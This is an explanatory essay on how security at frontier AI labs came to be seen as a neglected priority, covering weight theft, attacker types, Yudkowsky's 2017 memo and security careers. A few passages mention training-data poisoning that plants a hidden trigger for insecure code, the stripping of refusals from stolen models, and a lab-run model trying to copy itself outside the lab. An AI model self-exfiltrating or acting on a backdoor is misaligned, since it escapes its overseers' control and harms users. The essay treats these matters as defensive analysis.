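# How information security at frontier AI labs came to be recognized as a neglected priority

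## What AI labs need to protect, and from whom

Information security is the work of preventing unauthorized people from reading, copying or altering information. At frontier AI labs, the companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time, it means protecting the trained models and the research behind them. Between 2017 and 2019, a few people concerned with the risks of advanced AI warned that the labs protected this material poorly and that almost nobody was working on the problem. By 2026, the labs had security teams and written security commitments, and governments had begun to make rules. Judging whether the material had also become much harder to steal requires some knowledge of what the labs hold and who might try to steal it.

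### Weights, insights, code and data

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Training adjusts the numbers inside it, called model weights, until the function gives useful answers. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's limits. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organization RAND, focuses on weights because they are the product of the computing power, data and research that make a model expensive to build. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

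Weights are also easier to guard than a lab's other secrets. They fill terabytes, so a thief has to move a lot of data out of the lab's systems, and security staff can watch for this exfiltration. Few people need the whole file, so a lab can keep it on a small set of hardened servers. Researchers and customers mostly need the model's answers, which software can deliver without exposing the weights. However, the lab cannot easily disconnect those servers from outside networks, because paying customers expect the model to respond at any hour.

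Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to train and run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists among them the transformer (the design underlying most language models), methods for improving a model after its main training, and ways to make a finished model run faster. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An insight is spread across code on laptops, design documents, chat threads and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Some of the most valuable insights are also the shortest. Experts at a RAND workshop said that an idea as compact as the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call.

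Source code falls between the two. A lab can keep it in a central store and control who opens it, but researchers write and run code every day, so copies spread across many machines. A full training system may run to tens of thousands of lines, too many to memorize but few enough to fit on a memory stick. Training data is bulky (rumoured to be more than ten terabytes for GPT-4), but labs scrape much of it from the public web or buy it from dealers who also sell to others. A lab can still keep secret how it chose and cleaned the data, and that knowledge is an algorithmic insight.

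Some of the most sensitive weights belong to models that customers never see. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, lists versions without safeguards, which labs use for testing, and models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. Other developers choose to publish their models' weights, and guarding a copy of those against theft achieves nothing because anyone can download them.

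### What a thief gains

*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Nevo, who led RAND's report on securing model weights. Nevo explains that a thief avoids the cost of training the model and can then run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at 2024 prices. A lab that sells access to a model can monitor requests and cut off a dangerous customer, but it can't see what a thief does with the model on their own machines. The stolen model may still refuse some requests, as the lab trained it to, but the thief can remove those refusals with a little more training.

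A stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, though it gives the thief nothing to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that exploiting it takes chips, data and engineers, so the thief must have these or find a buyer who does.

According to Nevo, how long stolen weights stay valuable depends on the thief's purpose. For a country that wants to lead the AI industry, the weights lose value when a better model arrives within months, though the theft may still have saved it years. A group that wants to do one terrible thing needs only a model good enough to help, and the stolen model stays useful for that purpose even after a better one is released elsewhere.

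Running costs are a more serious limit. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which labs stop making training runs larger and spend a hundred times more computing power on running each model. Stealing the weights would then save a thief only the cost of a GPT-4-sized training run, which falls about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay the larger cost of running the model. That running cost matters most to a thief who wants to serve millions of customers. It protects the public less against a small group with a narrow aim, unless the dangerous answers take enormous amounts of computation to produce.

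### Harm to the public

The theft of an AI model could harm the public as well as the lab that built it, because the thief could misuse the model. Nevo worried most that a capable model might help someone make a biological weapon that kills millions, though in 2024 he thought it unclear whether language models could yet make a decisive difference. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written after a jump in AI hacking ability in early 2026, describes faster cyberattacks and new pandemics as possible results of a theft. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses poor cybersecurity as its example of a risk factor, a condition that makes other harms more likely. Researchers call the worst of these outcomes global catastrophic risks (GCRs), which are risks of serious harm worldwide, such as an engineered pandemic or uncontrolled AI.

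Theft could also change how the labs behave. A developer with a comfortable lead has time for months of safety testing, but it loses that time if a rival steals its model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners.

Direct evidence for this is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game of repeated choices. Safe development moved a player one step forward. Unsafe development moved the player one and a half steps and paid more, but raised that player's own chance of a setback. The results did not support the preregistered hypotheses. Players took no fewer chances when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general taste for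 risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, a pattern that held in every version of the analysis. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version and not in another. The game also differs from a company's decision about how long to test a model, because players risked only their own winnings.

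On the other hand, better security might speed up the race between AI labs. A 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, on which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds, shows how the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, applies the same logic to theft. Winning is worth less if a loser can steal the winner's model, so better security makes winning more valuable. The post presents this effect as plausible without calling it likely. It is therefore uncertain whether security speeds up or slows down racing, and the public case for guarding weights rests more firmly on preventing misuse.

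### Theft and tampering

An intruder can alter a model as well as copy it. Security specialists divide their work into confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping systems running). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes two aims of tampering. Sabotage makes a model worse at its job, and ordinary performance tests will often catch it. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker, for instance by writing insecure code whenever its input contains a hidden trigger phrase.

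Some tampering requires no break-in. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by researchers at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant such a trigger in models of several sizes. An attacker could put documents like these on public websites and wait for a lab to collect them. Banerjee and Aarne think that market incentives protect availability well, because outages drive customers away, and that confidentiality has received some attention but integrity too little. Most of the effort to secure the labs has likewise focused on theft.

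### The attackers

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by operational capacity, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with $1 billion. Four kinds of attacker matter most for the labs.

Criminals mostly want money. The larger groups steal trade secrets or lock victims' files for ransom, while some low-level hackers break into systems for amusement. A rival lab can make more use of a stolen insight because it already has the chips and engineers to exploit it. It may not need to hack anything if it can hire someone who remembers how the work was done. It can also copy a stronger model's abilities without stealing the weights by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation.

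Insiders are people with legitimate access, such as employees and contractors. They may steal for money, under blackmail or out of conviction, and many leak by accident, through a conference talk or a chat with a friend. Nevo illustrates the danger with a calculation. If a lab lets 50 employees read its weights and is 98 percent confident in each of them, the chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent, so a leak is more likely than not. With five employees, the chance of a leak drops to about 10 percent. The calculation depends on employees deciding independently, and the 98 percent is a guess, but it explains why security specialists care so much about how many people have access.

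States can do everything other attackers can, and they can take their time. A leading intelligence service may put a hundred people on one operation, intercept communications and shield its hackers from prosecution. It can also bribe an insider or place one. Investigators attribute the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, to Russian foreign intelligence. The attackers hid a backdoor in a routine software update that 18,000 organizations downloaded, then chose more than 200 of those organizations to exploit. They had about 14 months of undetected access.

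Experts consulted by Nevo's team disagreed about whether a company can resist such an opponent. Some thought standard industry practice would be enough, while others thought no physically possible defense would work. Nevo thinks past breaches prove the optimists wrong, but he also finds the pessimists a little too gloomy, since states have failed to get some secrets they badly wanted. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage grants that an attacker has many ways in and needs to succeed only once. He still thinks the effort can be worthwhile, and considers model weights a good thing to protect.

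*Closing the AI Security Gap* also includes a newer possible insider, a model running in the lab that tries to copy itself outside the lab.

### Why a lab may spend too little

A company that considers only its own profits will weigh the cost of security against only its own losses from a theft. In an invented example, a theft would cost a lab $2 billion in lost business and do $20 billion of harm to the public, and a $100 million security programme would cut the chance of theft from 3 percent to 1 percent. On average the programme saves the lab 2 percent of $2 billion, or $40 million, so the lab turns it down. It saves the lab and the public together 2 percent of $22 billion, or $440 million, more than four times what it costs. Whenever outsiders bear part of the harm, security is worth less to the lab alone than to the lab and the public together.

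Lawsuits could narrow the gap by making the lab pay, but they may not close it. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a firm cannot pay out more than it has, and its victims absorb the rest. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so this limit matters mainly for the very largest harms, which are the ones that concern people worried about catastrophe. A court would also have to hold the lab responsible for what a thief did with its model. Competition further discourages strict security, because it slows research and the first company to market stands to gain a great deal.

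A lab has commercial reasons to spend on protecting its weights and insights, since they are what it sells. The basic protections are cheap, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have many of them. But the commercial motive weakens as attackers become more capable. A foreign intelligence service that copies a model for its own use may never take a customer from the lab, and stopping it costs far more than stopping a criminal gang. A profit-minded lab would therefore probably defend itself fairly well against criminals and rivals, but not against states.

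### Four measures of neglect

A neglected priority is a problem that matters a great deal but has few people, little money or no clear owner. For information security at the labs, neglect has four measures: attention from researchers, officials, executives and the press; the number of skilled security professionals working on the problem; written commitments, including both labs' promises and governments' requirements; and the protection achieved against a named class of attacker.

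An assessment of a lab's security has to specify the attacker, because no system is secure against everyone. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, for example, judges that the frontier labs in 2026 could broadly withstand criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. A lab's protection can also weaken without any change at the lab, as attackers get faster. The same commentary reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026.

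A lab's security can fail to improve even as attention, staff and commitments grow. A hypothetical lab in 2023 has five security specialists, no published policy and 300 employees who can copy its model weights. Three years later, newspapers write about AI theft every week, and the lab has 80 specialists and a policy that commits it to defending against states. But the specialists have spent their time on customer data and office laptops, and the 300 employees have kept their access because removing it would slow research, so a foreign intelligence service could still bribe one of them to copy the weights.

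## Warnings written before 2020

In the 2010s, AI researchers published much of what they learned. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) describes norms that "strongly point towards openness". Many papers came with source code, and other groups reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. A lab has no reason to guard a method it has published, so anyone who wanted labs to protect their research from theft first had to persuade them to keep some of it secret.

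### Why researchers published

Publishing let researchers build on each other's work and turn theory into products sooner. Companies gained too. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that a company doing open research builds "absorptive capacity", the skill to keep up with the state of the art.

There was also a political reason. Some people hoped, and others feared, that researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or beat people at most intellectual work. Krakovna wrote in *Clopen AI* (2016) that many people were justifiably afraid of letting a few developers build such a system and choose its values. OpenAI, founded in 2015, originally meant to make its findings public and royalty-free, according to the Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*.

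Bostrom distinguished several kinds of openness. He thought sharing safety techniques and goals was plausibly good for present and future generations, but sharing source code and scientific results could make the race to build advanced AI so close that a developer who accepted any delay for safety could not win. Part of this argument also applies to theft, since it spreads source code too, but Bostrom was considering what developers should choose to release. Brundage and colleagues found that when labs withheld results, they usually did so to protect their intellectual property.

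### Yudkowsky's 2017 memo

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wanted much more secrecy and blamed OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk for starting "an openness fad". He had also complained that no AGI project was good enough to join. When an AI researcher asked what a good one would need, he answered in November 2017 with a memo that MIRI published in 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*.

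The memo lists six requirements: trustworthy leadership, the ability to keep research secret ("closure"), strong operational security ("opsec"), a commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of how hard it is to make AGI safe, and enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious rivals. Yudkowsky described different levels of performance for each requirement.

| Grade | Operational security | Closure |
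|---|---|---|
| Token | Random people cannot wander through the building. | Staff accept that some colleagues want to keep code and ideas secret. A researcher can avoid publishing at moderate personal cost. |
| Improving | "Your little brother" cannot steal the project's secrets. Staff encrypt material, and members of the closed group sign confidentiality agreements. | Some staff understand why secrecy matters and work as a closed group with the leaders' approval. |
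| Adequate | Major governments cannot steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort. Everyone passes screening like that for a government security clearance. The code runs in a guarded server room with no outside network connection, not on Amazon's cloud. | Everyone agrees with closure, and information reaches only those who need it. |
| Excellent | The project has military-grade or national-security-grade protection. | (The memo has no such grade.) |

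The second and third grades of operational security are far apart. Criminal gangs, rival companies and bribed employees are all more dangerous than a little brother and less capable than a major government, but no grade marks the point at which a lab could stop them. This is probably because Yudkowsky, as he wrote, tended to sort projects into "adequate" and "not adequate", and gave more grades only because the researcher had asked for them.

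He also wrote about stealing code, whereas later authors wrote about stealing model weights. His definition covers both, since it includes any information that would let a thief recreate the code within about a year. The isolated server room is more outdated, because labs now have paying customers to serve.

Closure deals with secrets that researchers disclose themselves. Because researchers publish by default, a lab with strong security can still give away its best idea in a conference talk. Yudkowsky described the usual argument against withholding ideas, which is that someone else will probably publish something similar six months later. He replied that leaked ideas could let another group build a dangerous system with a tenth of the labor, though he did not explain how he reached that figure. He added that if two projects merged, the result would be only as closed and as secure as the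 weaker one.

When the memo appeared in 2022, readers on the forum LessWrong found gaps in both requirements. A commenter named Ofer pointed out that researchers can quit and take what they know to a competitor, however good the lab's security is. Another, lc, doubted that government-style screening would teach anyone to keep secrets, since it is mainly meant to filter out likely spies. lc suggested testing staff instead. A manager could offer an employee in one section a bonus for getting a secret out of another section, then see whether that section reports the suspicious questions.

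### The dangerous year

Yudkowsky had one scenario in mind when he argued that a lab's security should withstand major governments. In it, a careful lab builds an AGI but cannot yet trust it with even the limited task its builders intend, which is to stop anyone else from destroying the world. The lab needs at least another year to make the system safe enough. Until then, only the builders' own restrictions keep it from doing great harm, and anyone with a copy of the code could remove them, run the system at full power and destroy the world.

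The argument needs four premises. Yudkowsky states the first three, and the fourth follows from his other requirements for a good project.

1. The lab will have a dangerous system at least a year before it can use that system safely.
2. Someone who copies the code can remove the safeguards and cause a global catastrophe soon afterwards.
3. At least one of those who obtain a copy will do so.
4. The original lab is careful enough to hold back, and far enough ahead that nobody else builds a similar system during the year.

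People who think AGI will be easy to make safe would reject the first premise. Yudkowsky put Google's co-founder Larry Page in this group. In the 2022 discussion, the commenter Mitchell_Porter hoped that researchers could work out how to give an AGI good values before anyone built one, then spread the method widely so that whoever built the first AGI would know it. That plan calls for sharing more safety research, but it doesn't require sharing everything else. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that he might endorse the plan if AGI were 200 years away, but he thought 8 or 25 years more likely.

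The second premise depends on how quickly AI becomes powerful and what a thief needs besides the stolen system. If AI improves gradually, a thief who uses a stolen system will face defenders with systems almost as strong. The thief may also lack the chips to run it at full power. Someone who expects progress to be slow and expensive can therefore accept that theft is harmful without accepting that a single theft would end the world.

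The third premise is easier to defend than it looks because it requires only one careless owner. If four governments each obtain a copy, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of handling it carefully, the chance that all four do so is 0.8 to the power of 4, or about 41 percent. The governments might not decide independently, and a shared fear of the system could make all of them more cautious. But Yudkowsky thought at least one state's leaders would misjudge the danger and that each state would fear the others.

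The fourth premise was the furthest from being true in 2017, even in Yudkowsky's view. He thought DeepMind might have a chance if it closed off a group of researchers, gave them trustworthy leaders, adopted adequate operational security and somehow learned to take the difficulty of the problem seriously. He thought OpenAI was further behind in several respects. Keeping a system away from thieves does little good if its owner is about to misuse it, so the case for security depends partly on who owns the system. Advocates of openness could add that secrecy makes a careless owner harder to correct. In 2022 the commenter CronoDAS warned that secrecy encourages groupthink and leaves fewer people to say when a project is about to do something stupid.

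A more modest argument for security does not depend on most of these premises. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is worth guarding even if it could never destroy the world by itself and no particular year is especially dangerous. But this argument justifies protection only in proportion to the harm, so labs could give up some security to reduce cost or move faster. In Yudkowsky's scenario they could make almost no such tradeoff, because a single leak would be fatal.

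### The doubt about military-grade security

Yudkowsky did not recommend his own top grade, military-grade security, because he found it hard to see how an attempt to get it "could avoid being counterproductive". He thought an organization able to supply that much force would probably gain power over the project, and he doubted its leaders would be trustworthy or committed to the common good. He also worried about how the attempt would change people's thinking about AGI in general. He had the same worry about government sponsorship, even from a country as small as Iceland.

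To earn the memo's "adequate" grade, a lab must defeat routine spying by major governments, and other governments have the most experience of doing that. Yudkowsky listed an isolated server room, guards and screening, but he did not estimate what they would cost or say how a private lab could run them without state help. If private measures aren't enough, a lab must either depend on one government for protection or remain exposed to theft by another.

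### A memo few people could read

The memo stayed private for four and a half years. Yudkowsky mentions one original reader, the unnamed researcher who asked the question. Others may have heard parts of the argument in conversation. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists comparing views of the strategic landscape with other AI safety groups among that year's priorities, but does not say that MIRI showed them the memo.

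An outline became public almost at once. In a fundraising post on December 1, 2017, MIRI (2017) listed "strong opsec, research closure" among seven conditions for an adequate AGI project and wrote that no existing project met them all. MIRI did not explain in the post that "strong" meant able to withstand major governments, but it promised to say more about the conditions.

A reader later asked when the details would appear. A reply in the comments on *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, posted in November 2018 or later, said that some of the topics were "reasonably sensitive" and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it was comfortable publishing. The reply explained what MIRI meant by trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good, the two conditions it thought least clear, but gave no tests for operational security or closure.

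Bensinger published a lightly edited version on May 30, 2022. He explained that staff had tried several times to revise it and disliked the results, and that MIRI had become less sure of the best way forward and more hopeful that candid discussion would help. Any influence the memo had on labs before 2022 must have come through private contact.

### Other early texts

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* reached far more people. It has 26 authors and grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, nine months before Yudkowsky wrote the memo. Most of it concerns what people might do with AI, such as automating cyberattacks, arming drones or spreading propaganda, and it mentions theft from AI developers only in passing.

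Brundage and colleagues noted that someone who breaks into an AI-based system may be able to steal its algorithms or trained models. They also thought that limiting the spread of code was unlikely to fully prevent misuse on its own, partly because well-resourced attackers can obtain the code through espionage. Yudkowsky thought labs had to prevent this kind of theft, while Brundage and colleagues treated it as a limit on what secrecy could achieve and were more hopeful about reducing the danger from less capable attackers.

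Several of their questions for further research come closer to lab security. They ask whether a chip could block copying of a trained model until the original was deleted. They suggest sharing the most dangerous results only with organizations that have effective information security and perhaps accept random inspections. They also consider letting customers use a model through a central service without receiving the code, as AI companies now commonly do. Outsiders might still reconstruct the model from its answers, and the service could concentrate power in a few organizations where insiders might abuse it.

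The report's four main recommendations do not include developers protecting their own models. The nearest is a general recommendation to borrow good practice from fields such as computer security, for example "red teaming", in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. The report also warns companies not to use fears of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. That warning made sense when openness was the norm, but it also shows how far the report was from recommending the closed and guarded labs that Yudkowsky had in mind.

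In its charter, released in April 2018, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The programmer Simon Willison compared successive versions of OpenAI's official mission statement and found that the 2018 version dropped an earlier line about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities". Withheld research is more tempting to steal because rivals can no longer just read it, but the charter's clause on publishing sets no standard for protecting it.

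In November 2018, MIRI announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that it would keep most of its results internal unless someone specifically decided to release them. It did so partly because it feared that insights into making AI safe might also help others make it more powerful. Researchers had also found that they thought more freely when they didn't have to judge in advance whether an idea was safe to share. MIRI expected the policy to make recruitment, collaboration and fundraising harder and to reduce outside feedback. The announcement does not discuss how MIRI would prevent theft of the results.

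### Who had heard the warning by the end of 2019

People at the leading labs had met the general idea. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which mentions both the theft of trained models and espionage against AI code, had three co-authors from OpenAI: Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic with Clark and others. Three people from DeepMind attended the workshop. Their involvement doesn't show that any of them saw these threats as an urgent problem for their own employer.

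Clark (2018) presented OpenAI's charter to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on April 18, 2018, days after its release. Legislators could learn from the charter that some AI research might become too sensitive to publish, but not that a foreign intelligence service might steal it. Outside the labs and government, a post in June 2019 encouraged people worried about global catastrophic risks to consider careers in information security.

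The public texts gave labs reasons to keep secrets and a few hints that others might steal them. But the demand that a lab be able to withstand a major government, along with concrete tests of that ability, was in a memo that almost nobody outside MIRI's circle could read.

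## Career advice that sent security professionals toward AI, 2018–2025

Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that spends part of its money on reducing global catastrophic risks (GCRs), began looking for a full-time information security expert in February 2018 and still had not found one by June 2019. That year, two of its staff, Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser, published *Information security careers for GCR reduction* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good with money and careers. They suggested that people already worried about catastrophic risks could become security experts if existing experts would not come to work on those risks. The post gave their own view, not Open Philanthropy's.

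### Why the search failed

Open Philanthropy wanted someone who could judge which protections were feasible, help the organizations it funded put them in place, and draw more security experts into work on catastrophic risks. Senior professionals and candidates told its staff that security was a "seller's market". A talented expert could usually choose among several jobs with six- or seven-figure pay, often running large teams on interesting problems. Open Philanthropy's job carried less prestige and would probably help the expert's later career less than a few years at a large technology company. The duties also varied by grantee and matched no standard job title, which made the job look risky to cautious candidates.

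Open Philanthropy's staff also had trouble judging candidates because they knew little about security. A poor choice could do damage, since the expert would probably handle sensitive information and learn where each organization's systems were weak. A funder has to be especially careful because its grantees might accept the expert's help despite having misgivings. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that once more people worried about catastrophic risks had security training, some of them could help vet candidates.

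Several of these difficulties would not apply to a frontier lab, which hires for itself, can offer a recognizable job title and has unusual systems that a good engineer might enjoy defending. The failed search is therefore weaker evidence about the labs than about small nonprofits, although the authors expected many of their grantees to have similar trouble.

### The case for retraining

In their post, Zabel and Muehlhauser predicted that states and others would mount increasingly sophisticated attacks on leading AI projects to steal their technology. They argued that theft would make a malicious or careless group more likely to be the first to use very advanced AI, and that it could also intensify a race and leave less time for safety research. Yudkowsky had argued in an unpublished 2017 memo that a single theft could end the world, but Zabel and Muehlhauser's argument requires only that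 theft make a bad outcome more likely.

That is a reason for labs to hire security experts, but it doesn't explain why they should be people who worry about catastrophe. The authors answered that someone who takes a job makes a difference only by doing it better than the person who would otherwise have had it. A recruit who had spent years thinking about the risks of AI might focus more on state attackers, which many companies don't try to stop, and on problems specific to very advanced AI. They would also care less about prestige, and might press the lab to do more work on preventing accidents as well as misuse.

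The post also covers biology. A researcher who looks for gaps in the world's defenses against disease, in order to close them, also produces a list that would be useful to a bioterrorist. The authors thought that states were probably running biological weapons programs and that states were also the most capable hackers. Some security experts could work in research instead, for example on cryptography that would let an AI project prove how it was using its computing power, which might help rival projects trust each other.

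Zabel and Muehlhauser made three estimates of how many security experts would be needed in jobs focused on catastrophic risks:

- In 2019 there was probably demand for about 3 to 15, mostly in AI.
- Within ten years, demand would more likely than not exceed 25.
- It was at least "plausible" that demand would exceed 75 within ten years, if projects to build very advanced AI grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated.

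They gave no method for these figures. "More likely than not" means a probability above 50 percent, but "plausible" could mean 10 percent or 40. It is also unclear which jobs count. Security engineers at a lab protect the same model weights whether or not they have ever worried about catastrophe, so the forecasts could come true under a broad definition but not a narrow one.

The first estimate mattered most to readers considering a career change. If 40 people had retrained for 15 jobs, at least 25 would have had to work elsewhere. The authors responded that security pays well and has plenty of other employers, but they recommended the switch only to people who could accept not finding a relevant job within a couple of years. Good candidates would already have a technical background, be able to keep secrets for long periods, and have a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system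 could fail. The authors suggested training in a strong industry team, such as Google's, or perhaps at a government agency such as the US National Security Agency (NSA). They admitted that they had not studied the path in much detail.

Staff at OpenAI and MIRI gave feedback on the post, so at least one person at a leading lab had seen the argument for specialist security teams by mid-2019.

### What readers disputed

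One commenter had hired security consultants a couple of times and found it no harder than other hiring. The commenter wrote that plenty of people could explain how to encrypt data on Amazon's servers, perhaps for $200 an hour or more, and guessed that Open Philanthropy wanted a much rarer skill, such as inventing new cryptography.

The authors answered that they mostly wanted a kind of security officer who would work out who might attack an organization, possibly including a state that had singled it out, and then design partly custom defenses. The officer would also find out how much inconvenience the staff would tolerate and train them to use the new systems. A security officer could pay a consultant to set up the Amazon servers. Open Philanthropy had already tried a few consultants, and they had not met its needs. The two sides were therefore describing different jobs. A client can specify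 a narrow technical task and check the result, but judgment about which attackers matter is much harder to check.

Another commenter, who had once tried to hire a security officer, questioned the plan to train newcomers. They suspected that it was harder to become good at security through a security career than to become good at machine learning through a machine learning career. Knowing how to secure a web browser, for example, might not help much with biosecurity. It might therefore be worth persuading established security experts to care about catastrophic risks, as well as training people who already cared about them.

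But persuasion was also difficult, because many security people the commenter knew thought effective altruists were wrong about catastrophic risks. A lot of them had similar fears, though, such as surveillance helping a totalitarian state entrench itself. This was one person's impression of their acquaintances, but the authors had also struggled to find experienced professionals who adapted easily to unusual threats.

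A third reader had seen people advise against the career and asked why. The authors recalled that the main concern was that there might be few important jobs in the next couple of decades, probably fewer than in AI policy. They replied that very few people were both worried about catastrophe and suited to security work, so demand might exceed supply even if many of them joined. This reply depended on how many people would retrain, which nobody knew.

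Readers also disagreed about where to train. A commenter who had run security at a startup thought junior government jobs might offer less flexibility and worse mentoring than a good company. The commenter recommended learning how to attack systems, responding to real intrusions, and practicing how to persuade non-technical colleagues to follow security rules. One of the authors mostly agreed, but added that someone with a government clearance might learn classified lessons about stopping foreign hackers. Another reader pointed out that the form for interested security experts required a Google account, which might deter those who cared about privacy.

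### From a funder's vacancy to the labs' defenses

Jeffrey Ladish, a security consultant who had given feedback on the 2019 post, was working on security at Anthropic by 2022. In May of that year, he and Lennart Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published a follow-up on the same forum. They argued that labs trying to build AGI needed an extraordinary effort to protect it, and that existing measures were not enough. They wrote little about hiring, which they left for a later post on careers.

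In 2019 the concern had mostly been about future projects, but by 2022 more of the evidence came from real AI systems. That year, Ladish and Heim used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to show how many ways a thief might get in. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each of whom probably had a laptop and some access to the model. The work also depended on rented servers and outside software, including an operating system kernel with more than 20 million lines of code. A malicious browser plugin on one developer's machine might be enough to steal source code.

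They also had a recent example in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. Early in 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into the company and took source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords. Ladish later described the attack in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). The group, which may have consisted largely of teenagers, got in by tricking people. If such a group could break into Nvidia, a young AI lab had little reason to feel safe from professional hackers.

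Ladish and Heim thought that protecting an AI project from ordinary criminals was difficult, but not extraordinarily so, and that protecting it from a state was extremely difficult. They still recommended starting at once with cheap measures, such as keeping software up to date and requiring two-factor authentication, because security is hard to add later. Stronger protection would require background checks, staff training and some painful tradeoffs.

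Ladish and Heim argued that a state would assign its best hackers to target a lab only if its leaders thought the technology was important, whether or not they were right. They expected the labs' products to attract governments first, since a government might want a language model for propaganda or a coding model for hacking. Later, governments could fear that a rival would build AGI first, as they had with nuclear weapons.

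One commenter agreed that labs could keep out most attackers but saw no way to stop the best-resourced states from stealing at least the source code, since an insider might change sides or an attacker might get in through a supplier. The commenter thought preventing such theft would take treaties or other deterrence. Someone, apparently Ladish, replied that nobody had tested whether a lab could withstand such a state, that it was worth finding out, and that if it was impossible, many plans for making AI safe would fail too.

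The commenter also argued that spying sometimes reduces danger. A government that learns its rivals are far from building advanced AI may feel less need to cut corners. Spies could also check, imperfectly, whether other countries were keeping an agreement. The commenter still expected better security to do more good than harm.

Another reader asked which secrets were worth guarding, since other groups had already built open versions of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. The reply was that labs were slowly becoming more careful about what they published. OpenAI, for example, had at first withheld the weights of GPT-2, an earlier language model. The openness of the 2010s still weakened the case for security, but less than before.

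### 80,000 Hours takes up the idea

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on careers that could help with the world's most pressing problems. It discussed the idea with Open Philanthropy's staff in 2019 and offered to put interested readers in touch with employers. Its full career review, written by the security specialist Jarrah Bloomfield with a contribution from Ladish, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023.

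Bloomfield opened with the hacking of John Podesta, the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. In March 2016 Podesta received a fake warning that someone had his email password. A campaign IT worker meant to reply that the message was "illegitimate" but wrote "legitimate", and Russian intelligence hackers got into the account. The leaked emails embarrassed the campaign shortly before the election, though nobody can say whether they changed the result. The incident shows how much can depend on a small mistake by security staff, and suggests that an organization should not rely on one person to spot a fake email.

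The review described a broader career than the 2019 post had, covering charities, foundations and governments as well as AI labs. It also explained how someone without a degree could start in IT support and move into security later. Bloomfield thought the work was less likely to do harm than other jobs in technology, because attacks often hurt outsiders, such as customers whose data a company loses. He also warned that many companies employ security staff mainly to satisfy regulations, and that those staff may find they achieve very little. He therefore advised newcomers to spend their first few years somewhere that already does security well, and noted that the small organizations that most need help are often the worst places to learn.

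In the comments, a reader asked why an organization couldn't hire ordinary contractors and explain its concerns to them, a question that had also come up in 2019. Bloomfield replied with two cases. In one, a company had explained to its contractors that it cared mainly about its mission, but they still wrote policies designed to reassure business customers and told staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. In the other, Bloomfield described the danger of a stolen AI model to the security chief of a large technology company, who suggested that the labs buy insurance. When Bloomfield objected that insurance would not stop a foreign state from using the model on its own citizens, the security chief first remarked that nobody could sue the lab over that, then agreed.

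These cases are more informative than the general claim that an outsider might not understand the mission. Both experts gave advice that would make sense for an ordinary company, but they were wrong here because they overlooked losses to anyone other than the client. Two anecdotes can't show how common this mistake is. Bloomfield also accepted that contractors could handle specific technical tasks and that some might grasp the larger purpose.

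The questioner concluded instead from the same cases that a small consultancy could serve many organizations if they mainly needed someone to explain their purpose to contractors. Relatively few people would then have to retrain. Another commenter preferred to solve the problem for one or two organizations first, and wanted each organization to have its own head of security, with the power to make decisions and the responsibility for results that consultants seldom have.

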